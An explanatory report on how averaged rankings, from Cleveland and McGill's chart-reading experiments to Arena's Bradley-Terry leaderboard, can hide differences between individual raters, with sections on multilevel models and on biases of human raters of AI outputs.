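# Do Average Rankings of AI Outputs Hide Differences Between Individual Raters?

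## Average rankings in chart reading and in AI evaluation

In human evaluation of AI, people judge what AI systems produce (chatbot answers, pictures, programs), and those judgements are used to compare the systems. This report calls these people raters, whether they are paid annotators or members of the public. Raters rarely agree on everything, but evaluators usually pool their judgements and publish a single order of systems, the aggregate ranking. It describes the average rater, and nobody can tell from the ranking alone whether it also describes most actual raters.

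Research on charts gives one reason to doubt that an average ranking reflects individual raters. Designers have long relied on a ranking of chart types by how accurately people read them, with bar charts ahead of pie charts. In *The Risks of Ranking*, Davis, Pu and colleagues (2022) repeated the underlying experiment, modelled each participant, and estimated that only about 22% of people share the average order. Judging a chatbot differs from reading a chart, so the figure may not carry over, but both fields average over people, which could conceal such variation.

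A company choosing an assistant for its lawyers wants to know what they will find useful, and the average visitor to a voting site may be a poor guide. Developers have a related problem when they train a system on pooled preferences, because this pulls it towards the average rater's taste. A system can also have a good mean score even though a minority of raters consistently found its answers unacceptable, which matters to someone deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

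Such rankings also matter commercially. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where people put a prompt to two unnamed systems and vote for the better answer. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that every major lab uses it and that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. The Chinese technology news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026) states that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion by October and that businesses increasingly want to know which system suits their own needs. Test scores can't replace the votes, because the two can differ. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, found that OpenAI's systems did better on standardized tests than in human preferences.

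### The 1984 chart experiment

The chart ranking comes from *Graphical Perception* by Cleveland and McGill (1984), two statisticians at AT&T Bell Laboratories. They proposed that people read charts by making elementary judgements, such as comparing positions along a common scale, lengths, angles or areas. They listed ten of these judgements, guessed their order from most to least accurate, and tested parts of that order in two experiments.

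In the first experiment, 55 people received the same 50 bar charts. Dots marked two bars, or two segments of stacked bars, and participants wrote down which was smaller and what percentage it was of the larger, by "a quick visual judgment". Ten pairs of values each appeared in five versions, three that required comparing positions and two that required comparing lengths. In the second experiment, 54 people saw each set of numbers as both a bar chart and a pie chart, and estimated each bar or slice as a percentage of the largest. Cleveland and McGill discarded the answers of a few people who had not followed the instructions, which left 51 in each experiment.

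They scored every answer as

log₂(|judged percent − true percent| + 1/8).

The logarithm turns ratios of errors into differences. If the true value is 40, an answer of 45 scores log₂(5.125), or 2.36, and an answer of 50 scores 3.34, so doubling the error adds about one unit. The 1/8 keeps the score finite when the answer is exactly right.

For each chart, Cleveland and McGill took the midmean of the 51 scores, which is the mean of the middle half. They averaged these midmeans within each type of judgement and ranked the types. Errors for length were 1.4 to 2.5 times those for position, and errors for angle were 1.96 times those for position. Converted back to percentages, the error was roughly 2.5 points for the best position judgements and about 6.5 for the worst length judgements. Based on these results, they recommended replacing pie charts and stacked bars altogether.

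The first step of this analysis removes individual differences by combining participants' answers to each chart into a midmean. The midmean ignores the most extreme half of the answers, which may come from different people on different charts. Given the outliers, it was a sensible way to estimate an average. Cleveland and McGill also compared participants with and without technical training, detected no difference in accuracy, and treated everyone as "a homogeneous sample". But two groups can have equal averages even when the people within each group differ a great deal. The researchers knew that people vary. One of their reasons for not rescaling areas to correct for misperception was that the necessary correction differs from person to person.

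Each participant judged every chart, so one person's answers are correlated. They wrote that modelling this correlation "would have been a substantial chore", and used the bootstrap instead. They drew 51 participants at random from the 51, with repeats allowed, recomputed the averages, and did this 1,000 times to see how much the averages varied. Because each participant's answers are always included or left out together, the confidence intervals reflect the correlation without a model of it. But the intervals describe only the averages, and don't estimate how many people read pies better than bars.

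*Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception* (Heer and Bostock, 2010) later repeated the experiment on Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, with 50 people per chart at five cents a judgement. The five original types came out in the same average order, although the length judgements were more accurate than in the laboratory. The study also added pie charts and bubble charts in the same format, and both did worse than the position judgements. This is good evidence that the average is stable from one crowd to the next. It says little about individuals, because two crowds with the same mixture of people would produce the same average, however varied the mixture.

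The order can also change with the task. *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, a more recent follow-up, found that area, which people estimate poorly, had the highest detection rate when they only had to notice an item that stood out, though it cautions that the images themselves may have helped. A study therefore has to hold the task fixed to distinguish variation between people from variation between tasks.

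### From judgements to a ranking of systems

The chart experiment ranked charts by participants' errors, whereas AI evaluators usually rank systems by raters' opinions, which they collect in three common forms.

The simplest way to rate AI outputs is to score them on a scale, such as 1 to 7 for helpfulness. The evaluator then ranks the systems by their average scores. But some raters score everything low, and if they happen to see more of one system's answers, that system will rank lower for reasons unrelated to its quality.

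A rater can instead mark each answer right or wrong, or acceptable or unacceptable, and the ranking then depends on the share of answers that passed. Raters can still differ in severity, because some set a stricter threshold for passing than others.

Pairwise votes largely avoid the problem of some raters being more severe than others. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose them for *Chatbot Arena* because a consistent grading standard is hard to set across many users. A severe rater who dislikes both answers can still pick the better one, so the severity cancels out. Pairwise votes still reflect the rater-by-system effect, which is how much more or less a rater favours a given system than the average rater does. For example, someone who likes terse answers will keep voting for the terse system.

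Turning votes into a ranking takes a statistical model, since no rater compares every pair. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a strength s, such that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

If A and B are equally strong, the probability that A wins is one half, and it rises towards one as A's strength increases relative to B's. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, write the same model as π_A / (π_A + π_B), where π is e raised to the power s. A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences between strengths affect the probabilities, so the analyst has to fix a reference point, for instance by setting one system's strength to zero. The basic model does not account for ties. According to Ameli and colleagues, Chatbot Arena's method counted a tie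 as half a win for each side.

Arena stretches the strengths onto a chess-like scale on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text ranking with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). With a 24-point gap, the first-placed system should beat the seventh in about 53 votes out of 100, since 1/(1 + 10^(−24/400)) is about 0.534. It should beat the second-placed system, which had 1520 points, in about 51.

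The Elo system, used in chess, uses the same curve but updates both competitors' ratings after every game, so the results depend on the order of the games and the step size the operator picks. TTS Arena's *Ranking*, the guide to a leaderboard of synthetic voices, notes that a Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter.

Arena moved from Elo to Bradley-Terry in December 2023, according to the University of Michigan (2025), whose researchers found that Elo rankings depended heavily on user settings. They also cautioned that Bradley-Terry can make a new system look stronger than it is when systems have uneven numbers of comparisons. Press reports still call Arena's scores Elo, which is harmless as a description of the scale.

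Arena attaches a margin of error to every score. In early September 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) listed the leader, Claude Fable 5, at 1507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes and the runner-up at 1505 ± 4 from 72,099. Arena also publishes a rank spread, the best and worst rank each system could hold given all the systems' margins. These margins measure how precisely the votes determine the average, not how much voters disagree, and they shrink as votes accumulate even if voters are deeply divided. The Bradley-Terry formula includes a strength for each system but no term for the person voting.

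### Adding a term for each rater

A multilevel model supplies that term. It is a regression that estimates the population average and each rater's deviation from it together. Suppose every rater scores systems A and B on the same set of prompts, and let d be A's score minus B's on one prompt. Severity cancels in the subtraction. For rater r and prompt i, the model is

d_ri = β + u_r + ε_ri.

Here β is the average gap between A and B across the population of raters. Rater r's own lasting gap differs from β by u_r, which has standard deviation τ across raters. The residual ε_ri, with standard deviation σ, covers everything that changes from one judgement to the next, including the prompt and the rater's passing mood. In the simplest version, u and ε both follow normal distributions centred on zero. A rank reversal occurs when β + u_r and β have opposite signs, meaning that rater r's own order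 of A and B is the opposite of the aggregate order.

The deviation u_r is also the source of the chore Cleveland and McGill describe. All of one rater's judgements share the same u_r, so they are correlated, with correlation τ²/(τ² + σ²). With illustrative values of τ = 0.5 and σ = 2 points on the rating scale, the correlation is only 0.06. Even so, 200 judgements from one rater provide only about as much information for estimating β as 16 judgements from 16 different raters. An analyst who omits u_r and treats all 200 as independent will greatly overstate the certainty of the estimate, an error that Davis and colleagues call pseudoreplication.

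To estimate one rater's own gap, the obvious method is to average that rater's n differences and ignore everyone else. With few judgements the result is mostly noise. The multilevel model instead uses partial pooling, which pulls the rater's average towards β, and pulls harder when the rater gave few judgements. The rater's own average receives the weight

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n),

and β receives the remaining 1 − w. The term σ²/n is the noise variance left in an average of n judgements. When it is large compared with the real spread between raters, τ², the rater's own data count for little.

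Suppose β is 0.4, so the average rater prefers A, and two raters each have an average of −0.4, an apparent preference for B. The first rater gave 10 judgements, so σ²/n is 4/10, or 0.4, and the weight on that rater's own average is 0.25/0.65, or 0.38. The estimate is 0.38 × (−0.4) + 0.62 × 0.4, or about 0.09, a very slight preference for A. The second rater gave 200 judgements, so σ²/n is 0.02, the weight is 0.25/0.27, or 0.93, and the estimate is about −0.34, still a clear preference for B.

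The first rater may disagree with the aggregate. The standard deviation around that rater's estimate is 0.39, so there is about a 41% chance that the rater really prefers B. For the second rater, the chance is about 99%. In real studies, the analyst also has to estimate β, τ and σ from all the raters together, which adds some uncertainty to both figures.

Public voting sites collect too few votes per person for this calculation to estimate individual taste well. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, fewer than three per user, spread over 50 systems. That is plenty for estimating an average, but for a typical voter the weight w would be close to zero, and the model would return something near the population average however much that person's taste differed from it.

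## The chart-reading experiment modelled person by person

To find out whether someone reads pie charts better than bar charts, a researcher needs many answers from that person about both. For their 2022 paper, Davis and colleagues collected 1,200 answers from each participant, whereas Cleveland and McGill collected 50 in their first experiment. A journal version of the 2022 paper followed in 2024.

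Matthew Kay, a member of the group, had already tried to bring individuals into a chart ranking with much sparser data. In *Beyond Weber's Law* (2015), Kay and Heer reanalysed an experiment in which 1,687 online workers looked at pairs of charts and picked the one with the stronger correlation. The experimenters had adjusted the pairs to find the smallest difference each person could reliably detect, then averaged these thresholds across people and fitted straight lines to the averages. One line accounted for 98% of the variation. Kay and Heer compared this practice to an architect designing "every home for the average family of 2.6 people". They objected that the fit looked so good because averaging had already removed the differences between people.

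Kay and Heer's own model used the individual thresholds, gave each person an offset from the average, and produced a coarser ranking. The 18 combinations of chart type and direction of correlation fell into four groups, each at least 1.5 times as precise as the one below it, and Kay and Heer declined to rank the charts within a group. They could also estimate how much people varied on each kind of chart. But each person had done only four tasks, all with the same chart type, so the data could not reveal rank reversals, however common they were.

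### Design of the experiment

Davis and colleagues kept Cleveland and McGill's task of judging what percentage one marked value is of another. Each chart showed five values as bars, a pie, stacked bars or bubbles (circles whose areas represent the values). The correct answer was one of 20 percentages, which ran from 5% to 95% in steps of five, plus a top one that the paper gives as 99% in one place and 100% in another. Each person saw all 80 resulting charts 15 times, in random order, and so made 1,200 judgements, 300 for each chart type.

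The experiment took 2 hours and 40 minutes on average and paid $22. Of the 200 Mechanical Turk workers who started, 118 finished. Davis and colleagues excluded nine of these for repeated, very large errors on the easiest proportions, which left 109 people and 130,800 judgements.

Showing everyone the same charts makes it possible to compare participants. If one participant got harder pie charts than another, the difference in their results would look like a personal weakness with pie charts. In some earlier versions of the experiment, a participant might see only one chart type, so comparing chart types also meant comparing different people.

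The repeats reduce the noise in each person's averages. Suppose a person's errors on single charts vary with a standard deviation of 7 points (an illustrative figure). With 20 answers per chart type, the difference between that person's averages for two types has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is as large as the measured gap between bars and pies. With 300 answers per type, it falls to about 0.6. The repeats can't average out the effects of oddities in the 80 charts, because everyone kept seeing the same ones.

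Bars served as the baseline because they had done best in every earlier study. Davis and colleagues picked the other three types partly because their average errors had been similar, which raised the chance of finding people who differed from the usual order.

The researchers first analysed their data using Cleveland and McGill's own method, which uses logarithms and midmeans. The results for the group as a whole were ordinary. Participants again read bars clearly most accurately, followed roughly by pies, stacked bars and bubbles, which had similar errors.

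### Building the model

Davis and colleagues built their model in steps, checking simulated data against the real answers to see what each version still got wrong. The first version resembles the traditional analysis. It reduces each person's answers for a chart type to one average error, which gives 436 averages, and assumes that they scatter around a mean for that type:

average error ~ Normal(β_v, σ)

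The symbol ~ means "follows the distribution", β_v is the mean error for chart type v, and σ is the standard deviation around that mean. This version can rank chart types, but it treats every difference between people as noise. It also allows impossible values, because a normal distribution has no limits, but the size of an error must be between 0 and 100 percentage points.

The second version replaces the normal distribution with a zero-inflated beta distribution. A beta distribution covers the range between 0 and 1, so it suits errors expressed as fractions, with 0.05 standing for 5 points. It excludes 0 itself, yet participants often got the answer exactly right. The zero-inflated form therefore treats exact answers separately:

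error = 0, with probability π

error ~ Beta(μφ, (1 − μ)φ), with probability 1 − π

μ is the mean size of the errors that aren't zero. A higher precision φ means these errors cluster more tightly, because their variance is μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ). The overall mean error is (1 − π)μ. If someone is exactly right 20% of the time (π = 0.2) and off by an average of 9 points otherwise, their mean error is 0.8 × 9, or 7.2 points.

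The third version works with single answers and adds a deviation for each person on each chart type:

logit(μ_vp) = β_v + U_vp

The logit of μ, log(μ/(1 − μ)), maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, so adding a deviation can never produce an error outside that range. From this version on, β_v is on the logit scale. U_vp is person p's deviation on chart type v. Each person's four deviations follow a joint normal distribution, and the model estimates their correlations.

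Equal deviations on the logit scale become unequal when converted back to points. If β_v is −2.3, the average person's μ is 9.1 points. A deviation of −0.3 lowers it to 6.9, while a deviation of +0.3 raises it to 11.9. Poor readers can therefore be further from the average than good readers. In the data, on some chart types, the best participants beat the average by up to 5 points and the worst fell short by up to 20.

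Each deviation combines the person's general accuracy, which is like a rater's severity in ratings of AI outputs, with an effect specific to the chart type, which is like a rater-by-system effect. General accuracy makes a person's errors on all four chart types larger or smaller together, so only the chart-specific effect can change the order of the four types for that person.

In the final version, the precision and the rate of exact answers also vary by person and chart type:

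log(φ_vp) = β^φ_v + U^φ_vp

logit(π_vp) = β^π_v + U^π_vp

Two people with the same mean error can now differ in how much their errors vary. One may be off by about 7 points every time, while the other is usually exact and occasionally off by 30.

Each person now has 12 deviations, three for each of four chart types. Davis and colleagues linked all 12 through one covariance matrix, with 12 standard deviations and 66 correlations. They reasoned that someone with small errors probably also gives more exact answers, a connection that three separate matrices would leave out. The shared matrix also extends partial pooling across chart types, so a person's answers about pie charts help estimate how well they read bar charts.

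The precision term is only a rough measure of consistency, or how closely a person's repeated judgements of the same thing agree. The model uses the size of an error, not its direction. If the true answer is 40, someone who always answers 50 makes errors of the same size as someone who alternates between 30 and 50. The model also has no term for the true proportion, so a person's errors may look scattered because some proportions are harder to judge than others. The 15 repeats of every chart would allow a direct measure of consistency, but this model doesn't provide one.

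Davis and colleagues fitted the model by Bayesian methods, which start from a broad range of plausible values for each unknown and narrow it using the data. For example, the starting range for the mean error on a chart type was about 1.7 to 50 points. They kept 6,000 draws from the fitted model. Each draw is a complete set of values compatible with the data, and the spread of the draws shows how much uncertainty remains.

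### How much people differed

For the average person, bars beat each of the other chart types by about 2 points. Pies came second, and bubbles and stacked bars were practically tied, with less than 1 point separating all three on average. The median error was around 5 points for every type. The average person was exactly right about 25% of the time with bars, and 5 to 7 percentage points less often with pies.

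People's mean errors on a given chart type had a standard deviation of about 2 points. Davis and colleagues concluded that swapping one reader for another changes the expected error about as much as swapping bars for pies does. Among the other three chart types, the error depends more on the reader than on the chart type.

This comparison doesn't show that people have different rankings. Suppose everyone made 2 points more error with pies than with bars, but some people were careful and others careless. Nobody would read pies better than bars, whether the standard deviation of errors across people was 2 points or 10. Some people can read pies better only if the advantage of bars differs from person to person.

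The correlations between chart types are better evidence. They were all positive, so people who read one type well tend to read the others well. The correlation was about 0.65 between bars and pies and 0.62 between pies and stacked bars, but only about 0.3 between stacked bars and bubbles. If people differed only in general accuracy, these correlations would be close to 1. A low correlation leaves more room for reversals, and the individual results for stacked bars and bubbles show many.

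Of the paper's three example participants, one was good at all four chart types, and another was particularly bad at stacked bars. The third did poorly with bubbles and was best with stacked bars, ahead even of ordinary bars. *Assessing Individual Differences in Graphical Perception* (Davis, 2023), a master's thesis on the same data, also ranks the participants against each other on each chart type. The five most accurate people overall stayed close to the top on all four. The bottom five mostly stayed near the bottom, but one ranked unexpectedly high on pies and another on stacked bars.

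To estimate how common each order is, Davis and colleagues simulated new people from the fitted model. For each of the 6,000 draws they generated 6,000 people, calculated every person's mean error on each of the four chart types, and counted how many had each of the 24 possible orders. The canonical order (bars, pies, stacked bars, bubbles) was the most common, but only about 22% of people had it. Fewer than 40% had bars first and pies second. The six orders that start with bars were the most common, and together they covered 75 to 80% of people.

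The remaining 20 to 25% do better with a chart type other than bars. The paper concludes more loosely that as many as 30% of people are probably not best with bars. It doesn't explain the difference, though 30% may be the upper end of the model's uncertainty.

### How much weight the 22% can bear

Only 22% of people had the canonical ranking, largely because of the choice of charts. Three of the four types were nearly tied on average, and Davis and colleagues had chosen them for that reason. If 77% of people were best with bars and the order of the other three were random for each person, about 13% would have the canonical ranking. The actual figure is higher, so people agree on the order below first place, but only weakly. If the four chart types had large gaps between them, many more of the same people would have had the canonical ranking.

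The count also ignores the size of a reversal. A simulated person with a mean error of 7.0 points on bubbles and 7.1 on stacked bars counts as departing from the canonical order, although the difference wouldn't matter in practice. The share of people who aren't best with bars is more informative, because bars had a clear lead on average. But it still includes people who read another type only slightly better, and the paper doesn't report how many people have a reversal of, say, more than 1 point.

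The 22% is a share of simulated people, generated from a model fitted to 109 participants. Later writers have sometimes missed this. *A case to study the relationship between visualization readability and literacy* (2024) reports it as a share of "the 118 participants". Simulation has an advantage over counting reversals in the participants' raw averages, because some of those reversals would be noise. But the result depends on the model, including its assumption that people's deviations follow a joint normal distribution. If a small group of people read charts in a completely different way, the model would not show them as a separate group.

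Davis and colleagues reply that they tried other reasonable distributions for the errors and reached the same substantive conclusions. This supports their use of the zero-inflated beta distribution, but it doesn't test the assumption about how people's deviations are distributed. The number of participants also limits precision. Even if the experiment had revealed each of the 109 participants' true order, a simple share of 22% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way.

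The result also depends on the mix of true proportions. In an exploratory test in the thesis, Davis added the true proportion to the model. Mean error differed by roughly 8 points between some proportions, more than the typical difference between people or between chart types. In the raw data, bars were best at most proportions, but other chart types did better at some. The exploratory test used only 26 randomly chosen participants, and the fitting procedure did not settle on stable estimates, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain.

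The expanded model still ranked bars first at every proportion Davis displayed, even where they weren't first in the raw data. This is because the model adds one effect for the chart type to another for the proportion, so it can't represent an order that changes from one proportion to the next. That would take a separate effect for each combination of chart type and proportion. The comparison between people still holds, since everyone saw every proportion equally often on every chart type, but a different set of proportions could have produced different shares.

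Participants' rounding is a further complication. About 70% of answers were multiples of five. When the true value was 60%, 373 answers were exactly 55, while only 214 were from 56 to 59. Nearly all the true values were also multiples of five, so someone who rounds will be exactly right more often in this experiment than with true values such as 58%. Davis and colleagues chose not to model rounding because the fitted curves otherwise followed the data well.

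The experiment covered one task on one crowd platform. The people who finished had accepted nearly three hours of repetitive work for about $8 an hour, and they may be more patient or more practised than other readers. Of the 82 people who quit, 47 did so before their tenth chart, so fatigue probably had little effect on who finished, though it could still have affected the answers of those who stayed. Davis and colleagues also cite experiments on other tasks in which even the average order did not hold, for instance when people only had to say which of two values was larger.

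*Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (Reda, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) objects to the whole line of research. It argues that people respond to the image in front of them, which depends on the data and small design details as well as the chart type. In one pair of experiments it describes, people had to find the odd map out among several. The task and the kind of data were the same in both, but a rainbow colour scale worked best when the odd map differed in its overall pattern, and a single-hue scale worked best when it differed in a local feature.

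This criticism applies to Davis and colleagues as much as to Cleveland and McGill. All of Davis and colleagues' evidence about stacked bars comes from 20 images, so a participant who did badly on them may have struggled with something particular to those images. Settling this would require more varied images rather than more repeats of the same ones. The basic finding still holds, because people who saw identical images differed in which ones they read well.

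### Attempts to repeat the finding

In the closest thing to a replication, *They Aren't Built For Me*, Khalaila, Harrison and colleagues (2025) had 11 blind or low-vision readers use touch to read raised-paper versions of the same four chart types, then refitted the multilevel model to their answers. Lane Harrison worked on both studies, so they aren't fully independent. The average order, based on Cleveland and McGill's midmeans, was bars, stacked bars, pies and bubbles. Stacked bars and pies were the other way round in Davis and colleagues' study. Individual readers' orders differed from one another much as they had in that study.

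These crossings are weak evidence of lasting differences between readers. Each reader judged 59 charts on average, or about 15 of each type, and the lines show plain averages of those answers. With so few judgements, many lines would cross even if all 11 readers shared the same underlying order. Khalaila and colleagues concluded that comparing this variation with the variation among sighted readers would require a larger study.

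There is also little direct evidence about why people differ. Davis and colleagues suggest that readers use different strategies, such as judging a pie slice by its angle, area or arc length, which could lead to different errors. They did not record strategies, so their data can't be used to test this. General skill with charts may not fully explain the differences either. In *Towards Exploring and Mapping Individual Differences to Hierarchical Levels of Visualization Comprehension*, Pandey and Quadri (2026) asked 20 people to describe what they understood from a set of charts. People with identical scores on a chart-literacy test reached different levels of understanding. However, the study was small, and interpreting a chart is a much looser task than estimating a percentage.

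### Reporting the size of errors

Davis and colleagues conclude that researchers should report the size of errors, with their uncertainty, instead of relying on ranks, and most of these objections don't undermine that advice. A rank treats a gap of 0.1 points the same as a gap of 10. The near-ties among pies, stacked bars and bubbles make the 22% a weaker measure of disagreement, but they are also a further reason not to rank those three at all.

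Davis and colleagues also recommend dropping Cleveland and McGill's logarithmic scale, because designers can't easily judge whether a difference on it matters. If errors are given in percentage points, designers can weigh accuracy against appearance or memorability. Davis and colleagues also say the whole distribution of errors is more useful than its average. A designer worried about serious misreadings can compare the charts at the 75th percentile of error or higher, while one who wants the most near-perfect readings can compare them at the 25th. When one value is half of another, for example, Davis and colleagues expect about 98% of answers to fall between 15% and 85%, and a designer can decide whether that is good enough.

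Long, Chang and colleagues (2026), who again include Kay, take this approach further in *Visual Decoding Operators*. They too complain that rankings hide differences between individuals. They broke chart reading into small steps, such as following a point down to an axis, and estimated the bias and variability of each step. They then combined the steps in six ways to predict how people would estimate averages in an earlier scatterplot experiment, without fitting anything to its results. One of the six combinations matched both the bias and the spread of the real answers. A ranking couldn't have produced this prediction, because it contains no error sizes to combine.

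Davis and colleagues' advice to designers is less convincing. They suggest using bars if an extra 2 points of precision matter, and otherwise not worrying much about the chart type, because differences between people are larger. But a designer usually can't choose the readers. If a chart makes every reader 1 point more accurate, that gain is real however much the readers differ in general accuracy. Differences between people weaken the case for a chart only when some people read it less accurately than the alternative, and then the designer needs to know how many do and how much accuracy they lose.

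## What a rater of AI outputs can be right or wrong about

Davis and colleagues could score every participant because each chart showed a true percentage. When a rater prefers one chatbot answer to another, there is usually no correct answer to check that preference against, so an evaluator can see that the rater disagrees with other raters but not whether the rater is mistaken.

Some judgements of AI outputs have a right answer, and for others an evaluator can set a standard. "Accuracy" means something different in each case.

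### Facts, standards and tastes

Accuracy has its ordinary meaning when the evaluator already knows the answer. The evaluator can plant factual errors in a text and see who catches them, ask raters whether a program works and then run it against tests, or mix human and AI texts and ask who wrote each one. The simplest score is the share of correct judgements. But that share depends both on how well a rater tells the two kinds of text apart and on how readily the rater answers "AI". Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d′ (d-prime):

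d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the hit rate, the share of AI texts the rater calls AI. F is the false-alarm rate, the share of human texts the rater calls AI. The function z converts a proportion into a point on a standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. Suppose one rater flags 90% of AI texts and 10% of human texts as AI, and another flags 60% and 1%. Both have a d′ of about 2.6, so they distinguish the texts equally well. With equal numbers of each kind, the first rater is right 90% of the time and the second only about 80%, because the second is more reluctant to answer "AI". This reluctance resembles severity in ordinary ratings. Someone who guesses has a d′ of zero, and someone who tends to get the answer backwards has a negative d′.

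When nobody can look up the answer, a panel of experts can supply the standard, and accuracy then means agreement with the panel. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) compares each of ten physicians with the consensus of the other nine, so that nobody's own vote counts towards the standard. Their mean agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.709. Kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two raters would agree on 60% of answers by chance and actually agree on 88%, kappa is 0.28/0.40, or 0.70. A rater with a kappa of 0.7 against this panel therefore does about as well as a typical member.

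A written rubric can replace the panel, but people may interpret it differently. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), three people used rubrics to score work that others had produced with AI, including humorous acronyms and messages applying for a sales job. The three raters' scores correlated with one another at only about 0.3. When rubric scores agree this weakly, a rater's low accuracy against them is little evidence of poor judgment.

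Raters may also replace the written standard with an easier one. Suppose a text makes ten claims and its source supports nine. The text is unfaithful under a strict rule, but a rater who goes by the overall impression will pass it. *Averaging Bias* (2026) proposes a test for this. An AI system checks each claim, and the analyst combines the results into a strict score and a simple average. If the average matches the human ratings at least as well as the strict score does, the raters were probably not applying the strict rule. The test requires accurate AI checks, but it works even if most of the human raters are wrong.

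A rater can't be right or wrong about matters of taste. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, and had 25 people judge each of a set of answers. One request was to write a metaphor about time. Most systems compared time to a river and some to a weaver. A rater who prefers the weaver isn't making a mistake, and an evaluator can measure only how far that rater's judgments differ from the others'.

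Many judgements combine all three. A lawyer comparing two AI-written memos may consider whether the cited cases exist, whether the argument meets professional standards and whether the tone is pleasant, then cast a single vote. In Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), one group of crowdworkers scored answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked, while another group marked specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A rater who gives a false answer a high score may therefore have missed the error, or may have noticed it and cared more about something else.

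### When the majority is wrong

Without a reference answer, evaluators often treat the majority's choice as correct and score each rater by agreement with it. This works well when raters make mistakes independently. If five such raters are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 94% of the time.

Agreement with the majority fails as a measure of a rater's accuracy when most raters share a bias. Suppose five raters see ten pairs of answers, and one answer in each pair contains a factual error. The correct answer sounds more confident in six pairs, and the false one does in the other four. Four raters always choose the confident answer, so they always agree with the majority but are right in only six pairs. The fifth rater checks the facts and is right in all ten pairs but agrees with the majority in only six, so an evaluator who removed the rater with the lowest agreement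 would remove the most accurate one.

Adding more raters doesn't help when each one is more likely to be wrong than right. If each rater has a 40% chance of being right about a certain kind of question, a majority of five independent raters is right about 32% of the time, and a majority of a larger group is right even less often. Some statistical models estimate raters' accuracy without a reference answer, but these estimates can also be wrong when most raters share a bias.

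Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers miss more factual errors when an answer sounds confident. They instructed several AI systems to answer either cautiously or assertively, and asked crowdworkers who couldn't see those instructions to mark factual errors. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. When the systems had no instruction about style, the crowdworkers reported factual errors in 4.3% of answers, while the researchers found them in 20.3%. The figures were 7.1% and 12.5% for cautious answers, and 2.2% and 24.6% for assertive ones.

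The researchers' own labels may contain mistakes, and they knew what they were testing. Each error rate also comes from at most 60 answers, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could be chance, though the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large for that. For each answer, the researchers used the most common of four crowdworkers' labels, so one person who spotted an error would have been outvoted. They also found that crowdworkers preferred longer answers, up to the point where they became repetitive.

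The systems in that experiment, such as Llama 2, are long out of date, so the error rates don't describe current systems. More recent work has found that what people hear about a system before they use it can also bias their opinion of it. Morabito and colleagues had 162 people complete three tasks with one of six AI systems. An introductory page described the system accurately, as more capable than it was, or as less capable. People who read the flattering description began with higher opinions of the system, and the gap narrowed with use but didn't close. The description had no detectable effect on the quality of participants' work, but the system's actual capability did.

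Morabito and colleagues then looked at how much each person's opinion changed during the session. Whether the system had met the person's expectations predicted this change well, with standardized coefficients of 0.47 for perceived usefulness and ease of use and 0.50 for perceived intelligence. The quality of the work did not predict it, with coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11, neither distinguishable from zero.

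This gap between ratings and performance is real, but its size is uncertain. An AI judge scored the work, and its scores correlated at only about 0.3 with those of human raters. Such noisy scores would make any link between quality and opinion look weaker than it is. Morabito and colleagues suggest that public leaderboards also partly measure expectations. Arena hides the systems' names until people have voted, which should prevent much of this unless voters recognise a system by its style.

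AI raters can share a bias as well. *HALLMARK* (2026) describes a test in which three AI systems judged whether citations were real. The majority judgment was correct for 97.5% of 80 fabricated citations but only 32.7% of 52 real ones. The real ones were unusually hard cases that were initially mislabeled in the benchmark. Still, anyone who scored raters against the majority would have marked down a rater for correctly accepting them.

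### Individual raters scored against known answers

Hosking and colleagues' pooled labels show that the crowd missed errors, but not whether some people missed far fewer than others. Research on whether people can recognise AI-generated content has the same limitation. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that average accuracy was mostly close to chance. Most reported only pooled accuracy, so Ramos had to assume that people within a study were much alike. Some results suggest they aren't. In one study, two people who assess applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy.

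The most detailed results on individual raters come from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*. They gave raters batches of 60 articles, half from newspapers and magazines and half written by AI under the same headlines, and never told them which answers were right. Four people who did not use AI for writing labeled about 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI, which is close to guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five people who often used AI for writing did far better, and they judged four more batches. The AI articles in the last batch came from o1-pro, which was instructed to avoid the usual signs of AI writing.

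| Rater | Hit rate, all batches | False-alarm rate, all batches | Hit rate, disguised o1-pro articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 90.0% |
| Expert 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 86.7% |
| Expert 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Expert 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% | 100% |
| Expert 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% | 93.3% |
| Majority of the five | 99.3% | 0% | 100% |

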